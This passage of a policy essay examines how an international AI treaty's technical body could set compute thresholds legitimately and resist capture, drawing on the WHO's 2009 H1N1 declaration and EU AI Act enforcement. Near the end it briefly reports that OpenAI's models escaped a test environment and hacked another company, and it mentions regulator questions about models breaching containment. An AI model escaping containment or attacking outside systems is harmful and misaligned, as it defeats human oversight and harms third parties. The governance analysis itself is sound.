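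Buchanan and Keohane also require integrity, meaning that an institution's conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. They cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed enforcement of its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A technical body would have the same failing if it lowered the threshold for everyone and then exempted an influential member's developers.

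Outsiders need information to judge any of this. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably assume the worst. They want a strong presumption in favour of openness, though they accept that openness can sometimes do harm.

An emergency cut to a compute threshold is difficult to justify publicly, because the evidence might include instructions for a weapon. The technical body could publish its methods, the number of models it tested and the amount of compute at which the danger appeared, and show the rest to outside reviewers with security clearance. If it published only the new threshold, governments would have to trust that the danger was real.

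Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites responses before adopting it. Esty (2006), in *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale*, similarly argues for wider use of administrative law in international policymaking. For an emergency value, comments could come after it takes effect but before the council votes on it. Thirty days is short for this, but long enough for other laboratories to check a few test results.

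An institution that is open to criticism should hear criticism of its goals too. The MIRI drafts start from the view that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. A government that joined for another reason, such as preventing cyberattacks, should be able to argue that the threshold should serve that purpose instead. The technical body could publish replies to such arguments and leave any change of purpose to the states.

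### States without frontier developers

Accountability to the wrong people can make an institution worse. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The technical body in the November draft would answer mainly to the United States and China, though its decisions would bind every member.

Most countries have no developer that could afford a very large training run, so a lower threshold would barely restrict them at first. But a dangerous model could harm them as much as anyone, so they would suffer if the United States and China kept the threshold too high. A country that hopes to build its own AI industry might instead worry that a low threshold protects the lead of countries whose companies trained larger models before the treaty.

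Such a country's consent may also not be fully voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states have little real choice about joining the World Trade Organization, because staying out would harm them so much. If members of an AI treaty sold advanced chips only to each other, a small country might join just to keep its data centres running. Its signature would then be poor evidence that it accepted the technical body's authority.

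The body's experts could make the imbalance worse. Most people with experience of very large training runs work in a few countries, often for the companies the treaty would regulate. Bodansky cites a similar concern about the International Organization for Standardization, whose industrial standards may lose legitimacy because large companies and delegations from industrialised countries dominate the process. A limit on members from any one country would help, such as the EU scientific panel's limit of three out of 60. A twelve-member committee with a limit of two would need experts from at least six countries, but it might have to turn down some of the best-qualified candidates.

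Giving every state an equal vote on interim values would be simple, but it is not obviously fairer. According to Bodansky, critics object that equal voting allows decisions by governments that are undemocratic and represent a small fraction of the world's people. The Montreal Protocol compromises by requiring that a two-thirds vote to adjust its limits include majorities of both developing and developed countries.

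An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the states with frontier developers and the states without them, so that neither group could permanently raise or lower the threshold on its own. Under a lapse rule, however, the states with frontier developers could end any cut by withholding their majority. The treaty would protect the other states better if it required both majorities to raise the threshold but only an overall majority to confirm a cut.

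Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires that outsiders can obtain information and challenge the institution, but not that everyone affected has a vote. Giving any member state the right to demand published reasons and an independent review would partly meet this requirement without slowing decisions much.

### What survey experiments find

Survey experiments can show whether learning something about how an institution works increases people's confidence in it. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They asked participants about the UN's work on military conflict and on climate change, and about the IMF.

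Some participants first read a favourable sentence about the organisation, for instance that it holds its meetings in public or responds to crises on time. Others read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Across the three areas, all six qualities tested raised confidence.

| Quality described to participants | Average increase in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
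| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

These effects are modest, but the largest is about the size of the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF among respondents who were given nothing to read. Efficiency and openness had similar effects, so a technical body that acted quickly but in secret could lose much of the confidence it gained from its speed.

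The results varied by subject. Five of the six qualities had a statistically significant effect for the IMF, and none did for climate change. For military conflict, which is probably closest to a compute treaty, only openness and good effects on domestic democracy were significant. This is a slight reason to think that public hearings would do more for a technical body's reputation than speed would, but separating the subjects made the groups much smaller, and real effects are easier to miss in small groups.

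Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi tested authority more directly in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding* (2017). In February 2016 they surveyed 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them.

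On average, the version made no significant difference to whether people thought the conference served an important role or should continue to make decisions. Participants noticed that majority voting with automatic effect left their country with less control than consensus with legislative approval. Among people with more interest in international politics, greater authority increased perceived legitimacy, though a result for one subgroup deserves less weight.

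This suggests that voters might tolerate an interim value that takes effect without a national vote. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Anderson and colleagues compared the versions with the most and least authority, their 95 per cent intervals included differences of up to 13 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Germany. About a fifth of the Americans still misunderstood some part of the description after a second attempt. In every version, governments made the decisions, and neither experiment included a question about experts who could bind the respondents' country.

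Whether an interim value binds a state depends on whether the treaty authorises it, not on public support. Approval in a survey also does not show that a government would comply. Ministers and senior officials would make that decision, probably with advice from the companies affected, and their views may differ from the public's. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports a survey of 860 members of such elites, who were studied because elites are central to creating, running and contesting international organisations.

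Surveys about AI usually ask which government should regulate it, or how strictly. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that people generally trusted the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. This is awkward for the November draft, whose council would begin with the United States and China. The finding might help an independent technical body if people saw it as a check on both governments, or hurt it if they thought it worked for those governments.

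## Capture and accountability: what has gone wrong, and which safeguards answer it

A technical body with a sound legal mandate can still be captured, meaning that its decisions come to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of one state. Under a compute treaty, a captured body could raise the threshold to please developers, or lower it to hold back a rival country's industry.

Critics accused WHO of being captured by drug companies in 2009, when it declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of a committee whose members it would not name. No investigation proved the accusation, but WHO's secrecy made it hard to dismiss.

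### How capture happens

Industry has the most obvious motive to capture the technical body. If the body raised a ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a handful of developers would profit and everyone else would share the extra risk. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often come to control their regulators, broadly because a few companies with a lot at stake are better organised than a public whose members each have little at stake. Experts may come to favour industry because they hope for a job or a research grant, or just because they hear from companies far more often than from anyone else, so bribery is rarely necessary.

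A powerful state can apply pressure through the body's budget and its senior appointments. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, partway through his term. US officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have complicated the case for war. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, but by then he had a successor.

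Experts can also share an outlook that favours one kind of decision, without anyone paying or threatening them. An ambiguous test result may look dangerous to people who have spent their careers studying AI catastrophes and harmless to people who have spent theirs building models. Whether this counts as capture is debatable, since the shared view may be correct.

Companies can also influence the technical body because they hold the data. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold in a year, but developers truthfully report only the evidence that suggests a threefold fall. An honest technical body would then lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24, instead of the 10^24 that the full evidence would support.

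The EU's AI Office already depends on developers in this way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In later requests, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission, and only the companies could give a complete answer.

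The Commission has ways to encourage honesty. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also interview a company's staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). A treaty's technical body would need similar powers, and its members would have to enforce them for it.

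### The 2009 pandemic declaration

In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through Mexico and the United States. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds all WHO members, the WHO Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 25 April, the day the committee first met. WHO also had a six-phase scale for pandemics. On 11 June, after consulting the committee again, Chan moved to phase 6 and declared a pandemic.

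That declaration triggered contracts that governments had already signed to buy vaccine. Drug companies had invested about $4 billion in developing the vaccine, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A year later, governments were trying to get out of the contracts, and billions of dollars' worth of antiviral drugs lay unused in warehouses.

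WHO named only the chair of the 16-member committee, John Mackenzie, and said that anonymity protected the others from outside influence. Cohen and Carter identified three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaking fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which makes influenza drugs and vaccines.

Their strongest evidence concerned earlier advice on antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden wrote the part on antivirals in WHO's 2004 guidelines, under which countries planning to use the drugs in a pandemic would need to stockpile them in advance. He confirmed that Roche, which made one of the drugs, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. The experts had declared their interests to WHO, but WHO did not publish a summary of them with the guidelines and later said it regretted "this oversight" (CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening*).

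National parliamentarians in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, criticised WHO on 24 June 2010. The Assembly's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) refers to "grave shortcomings" in transparency and the waste of large sums of public money. On the drug companies, it mentions only concerns about their "possible influence". The Assembly wanted health authorities to publish all experts' interests and to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions.

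WHO published the committee members' names when it ended the emergency on 10 August 2010. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* summarises the relevant interests that five members and one adviser had declared. Three of the five members declared only industry funding for the public laboratories where they worked. The fourth, Monto, had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each time, and his university unit had received a research grant. The fifth advised the airlines' trade association, and airlines had little to gain from a pandemic declaration. WHO had told the rest of the committee about these interests and had excluded nobody.

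Chan insisted that "at no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*). Neil Ferguson, the committee's adviser, said the committee had advised only on the virus and the stage the pandemic had reached, never on drugs or vaccines (Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*). This is only a partial defence, because the stage triggered the contracts.

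A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, investigated for WHO by reading internal documents and interviewing staff, advisers and industry representatives. Its May 2011 report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, finds no evidence that companies influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. WHO waited to declare phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several parts of the world, and people trying to trigger vaccine contracts would have had little reason to wait. On 5 June the expert committee still favoured staying at phase 5, according to the timeline in IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010).

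The early evidence was also alarming. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. Officials had spent a decade preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. Fineberg's committee thought that critics who suspected hidden commercial influence had underestimated public health's ethos of erring on the side of safety. If so, the experts' decisions reflected a shared outlook rather than corruption, but that does not help a government that paid for vaccine it didn't need.

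| Allegation | What the investigations established |
|---|---|
| WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies | True of several of them, by their own declarations |
| WHO concealed those ties | It kept the committee's names secret for more than 15 months and managed conflicts poorly, but nobody showed an intention to mislead |
| WHO changed the definition of a pandemic to justify the declaration | It removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from an online document in May 2009, without explanation. Fineberg's committee found that the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread |
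| Companies influenced the declaration | Critics produced no direct evidence, and Fineberg's committee found none |

Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO disclose experts' identities and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. The committee also recommended clear standards for disqualification and a designated ethics officer. WHO now routinely publishes the names and relevant interests of emergency committee members.

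The case also shows the risk of using a simple measure to trigger large consequences. Phase 6 depended on how far the virus had spread, not how severe the illness was, so a correct declaration led governments to buy supplies for a much deadlier disease. A compute threshold is a similarly rough measure of danger.

A developer that had lawfully trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP could also profit if the interim threshold were cut to 3 × 10^23 and this stopped its competitors from catching up. The technical body should therefore be as suspicious of a company that lobbies for a lower threshold as of one that wants a higher one.

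### Who wanted a higher EU threshold

Lobbying over the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold is harder to interpret because companies, governments and independent experts made similar requests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. An earlier paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, apparently written by Google in October 2023, opposed compute thresholds altogether.

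| Who | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | A higher threshold | To reduce the burden on their own companies |
| *Key concerns* | 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025 | The old figure would cover less capable models than the law intended |
| *Considerations* | Tests of performance instead of a compute threshold | Better methods achieve more with the same compute, so compute does not track risk |
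| The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter | An update, apparently to 10^26 FLOP | They had written the rules for 5 to 15 companies |
| Erben and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP | The regulator can examine only so many models |

Yoshua Bengio, whom Bertuzzi lists among the supporters of a revision, is one of the world's best-known advocates of strict AI safety rules and has no obvious reason to do developers a favour. The likeliest reason that he and the companies both wanted a revision is that the threshold was out of date. The companies still had an interest in the outcome, but their support for 10^26 is poor evidence that they had captured anyone who agreed with them.

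A better way to look for capture is to check smaller requests that independent experts did not make. *Key concerns* recommended that developers no longer track the compute they use to generate synthetic training data. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model and 4 × 10^24 on generating data for it uses 1.2 × 10^25 in total, which is over the EU's threshold. Without the data generation, it would fall below. The paper argued on practical grounds that developers may discard much of the data they generate and cannot easily separate the compute used for the rest. Even so, a captured body could grant such a request without changing the threshold itself, and few people outside the industry would notice.

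In April 2025 two groups that campaign on corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice, including separate workshops with the chairs. The companies had to implement the code, so there was a good reason to consult them in detail. Their better access gave them more opportunities to press for what they wanted, but it does not prove that they got it.

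### The scientific panel and the AI Office

The independence rules for the EU's scientific panel would have prevented much of the secrecy that hurt WHO. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to be independent of AI developers and forbids them from taking instructions from anyone. Members must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

Industry gives its views through the AI Act Advisory Forum. According to Uuk, the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial ones. Keeping interested parties in a separate forum lets the AI Office hear from companies without giving them a vote on the panel.

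These rules do less to guard against a shared outlook. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, both have backgrounds in AI risk and governance. Those backgrounds qualify them for the job, but people from the same field may share its assumptions.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than conflicts of interest. ABC News reported in July that the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 people, was adding 38. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the AI safety unit had only about 40 people in late September. These counts probably overlap. Eight think tanks have called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

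If releases continued at their earlier pace, about 65 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2026, and a unit of 40 people would have less than one full-time evaluator per model. A unit that size has to accept most of what developers tell it. A treaty's technical body would have the same problem unless its members funded enough staff to repeat some of the developers' tests.

### Exposing hidden influence

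If the technical body publishes its reasons and data, outsiders can check whether the evidence supports its decisions, which addresses the suspicion that grew around WHO. They would also see if the body changed its arguments to suit its conclusion, as ESMA did to some extent when it renewed its short-selling measure.

Publication could expose commercial secrets or help someone build a weapon. *Key concerns* describes a model's training compute as potentially "highly sensitive information", and *Considerations* warns that disclosing vulnerabilities could endanger the public. These concerns are reasonable, but they also give companies an excuse to withhold whatever looks bad. The technical body could show secret evidence to cleared reviewers and publish combined results for several developers. It should announce a cut to a threshold only when the cut takes effect, or developers might rush to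 start training runs under the old limit.

Experts' names should be easier to publish than evidence. David Salisbury, who chaired WHO's vaccine advisory group in 2009, told Cohen and Carter that secrecy might be justified where disclosure endangered an expert, as in bioterrorism discussions, but that pandemic influenza did not seem to qualify. The secrecy also hurt Salisbury's group, whose membership was public, because journalists wrongly blamed it for decisions that the anonymous committee had advised on.

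Conflict-of-interest rules deal with money more directly, but they shrink the pool of experts. Karl Nicholson, who had worked with drug companies and written part of WHO's 2004 guidelines, argued that excluding people like him could deprive WHO of important information. Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion, suggested consulting such experts but keeping them off decision-making committees. Her solution would suit a compute treaty, because engineers from the leading developers know things that nobody else does.

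The rules would have to cover shares as well as fees. A former employee's stake in an AI company could be worth far more than the payments that caused trouble in 2009, and a single decision about the threshold could change the stake's value. The rules could require members to sell their shares before joining.

Funding for institutions is harder to handle. A rule against all industry money would have excluded three scientists at public laboratories from WHO's committee, and many university AI researchers depend on developers for grants or computing time. It may be better to require disclosure of this funding and disqualify people only when a decision would affect their funder much more than its competitors.

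Disclosure does nothing about a shared outlook, because there is no payment to disclose. To counter one, the technical body could include people from other fields, such as aviation safety or medicine, and publish dissenting opinions. More varied members would take longer to agree, and some would need help with the technical evidence.

### Limiting the damage

Limits on the size and direction of changes work even if nobody discovers the capture. Suppose the states have approved a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and the body may change it by at most a factor of three. A company that controlled the body could raise the threshold only to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Allowing the body only to lower the threshold would prevent even that increase, but a country or developer that was already ahead might still try to use a cut against its rivals.

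A tight limit may not allow a large enough change in an emergency. A body that can only lower the threshold cannot quickly undo its own mistake. The drafters could fix the second problem by letting the body reverse its own cut, but never raise the threshold above the last value the states approved.

Automatic expiry prevents a measure from outlasting the evidence for it. The H1N1 emergency lasted more than 15 months, and the Council of Europe's assembly complained that WHO had been slow to reassess the risk. WHO's temporary recommendations to governments expire after three months unless WHO renews them, but the emergency itself had no end date. A deadline would have forced Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, to justify continuing it. The drawback is that a measure can expire while the danger remains.

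A ban on reissuing a value without new evidence would close the loophole in the MIRI drafts, but the body should not be the judge of what counts as new. An outside reviewer could check whether the body obtained the evidence after the first value took effect and whether it changes the assessment of the danger. The ban could still end a cut to the threshold too early, because a test that found a serious danger in March may be just as valid in April. If the council is deadlocked, that danger would go unaddressed.

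### Letting others intervene

If the treaty's parties can override an interim value, they can correct a bad one before it expires. But if any single government can override it, a developer has to persuade only that government. If an override requires a majority of all members of a 15-member council, the developer would have to persuade eight. Recorded votes and published reasons would make some of this pressure visible.

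An easy override also affects decisions that never reach a vote. If the United States or China could cancel any cut within a day, the Director-General would probably call both governments before announcing one, and might drop the idea if either objected. Making the override harder is less risky when the value is short-lived and limited in size, because a mistake would do less harm before the value expired. A power to set values for a year would therefore need an easier override than a power to set them for thirty days.

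Independent review stops the body from being the only judge of its own conduct. Fineberg's committee could see all of WHO's internal documents, and its members signed confidentiality agreements to read sensitive legal papers. But it reported almost two years after the pandemic declaration, too late to affect it. A treaty could provide for a small panel to check the evidence and procedure within about ten days, and for a fuller inquiry after the value has ended.

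Reviewers may also be too close to the people they review. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of the 29 members of WHO's review panel were on the roster from which WHO chose its emergency committees. Mackenzie, who had chaired the 2009 committee, was also on the panel at first, but he resigned from it and gave evidence as a witness. A treaty could bar current advisers from reviewing the body's decisions, though in a field with so few experts this would rule out some of the best-qualified people.

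Removing officials is the remedy for persistent misconduct, such as hiding a financial interest or ignoring the expiry rule. It is also the safeguard that most threatens the body's independence, as Bustani's dismissal shows. The treaty could limit removal to specified kinds of misconduct, give the accused official a hearing before an independent panel, and rule out disagreement over a threshold as grounds for removal. These limits would protect honest officials but make incompetent ones harder to remove. A single fixed term would limit how long an incompetent official could stay, and no official would be tempted to please governments in the hope of reappointment.

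### A body that never acts

Most of these safeguards make it harder to issue a bad value, but they can also discourage good ones. A Director-General who lowers the threshold may face an override, a review and an angry government, but faces none of these for leaving it unchanged unless disaster follows. Even then, it may be unclear whether a lower threshold would have helped.

A few years after H1N1, WHO received the opposite criticism, that it had acted too slowly. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it did not declare an international emergency until 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after more than 900 people had died. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. The accusations over H1N1 may have made WHO more cautious, although it had also lost staff and money since then and worried about how the affected countries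 would react.

The AI Office has faced similar complaints. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Fear of the member states is only one possible cause. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, it was unclear how far the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The New York Times also found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about stricter regulation because of its possible economic and geopolitical downsides.

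Stable funding would make a technical body less vulnerable to pressure from its members. If states paid their contributions several years in advance, none of them could quickly cut the body's funding to punish it for an unwelcome decision. Fineberg's committee proposed a fund of at least $100 million that WHO could use once it had declared an emergency. An AI treaty could similarly set aside money for urgent model tests, so the body would not have to ask for it when a government wanted to stop the tests. But states would also lose a useful way to discipline a wasteful body.

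The treaty should also require the technical body to justify leaving a threshold unchanged. Besides the regular six-month reviews, any three members could have the right to present evidence of a danger and receive a published answer within two weeks. The independent reviewers could then examine a refusal to change the threshold as closely as they would a cut. States might abuse this right by filing constant requests, so each could be limited to two a year.
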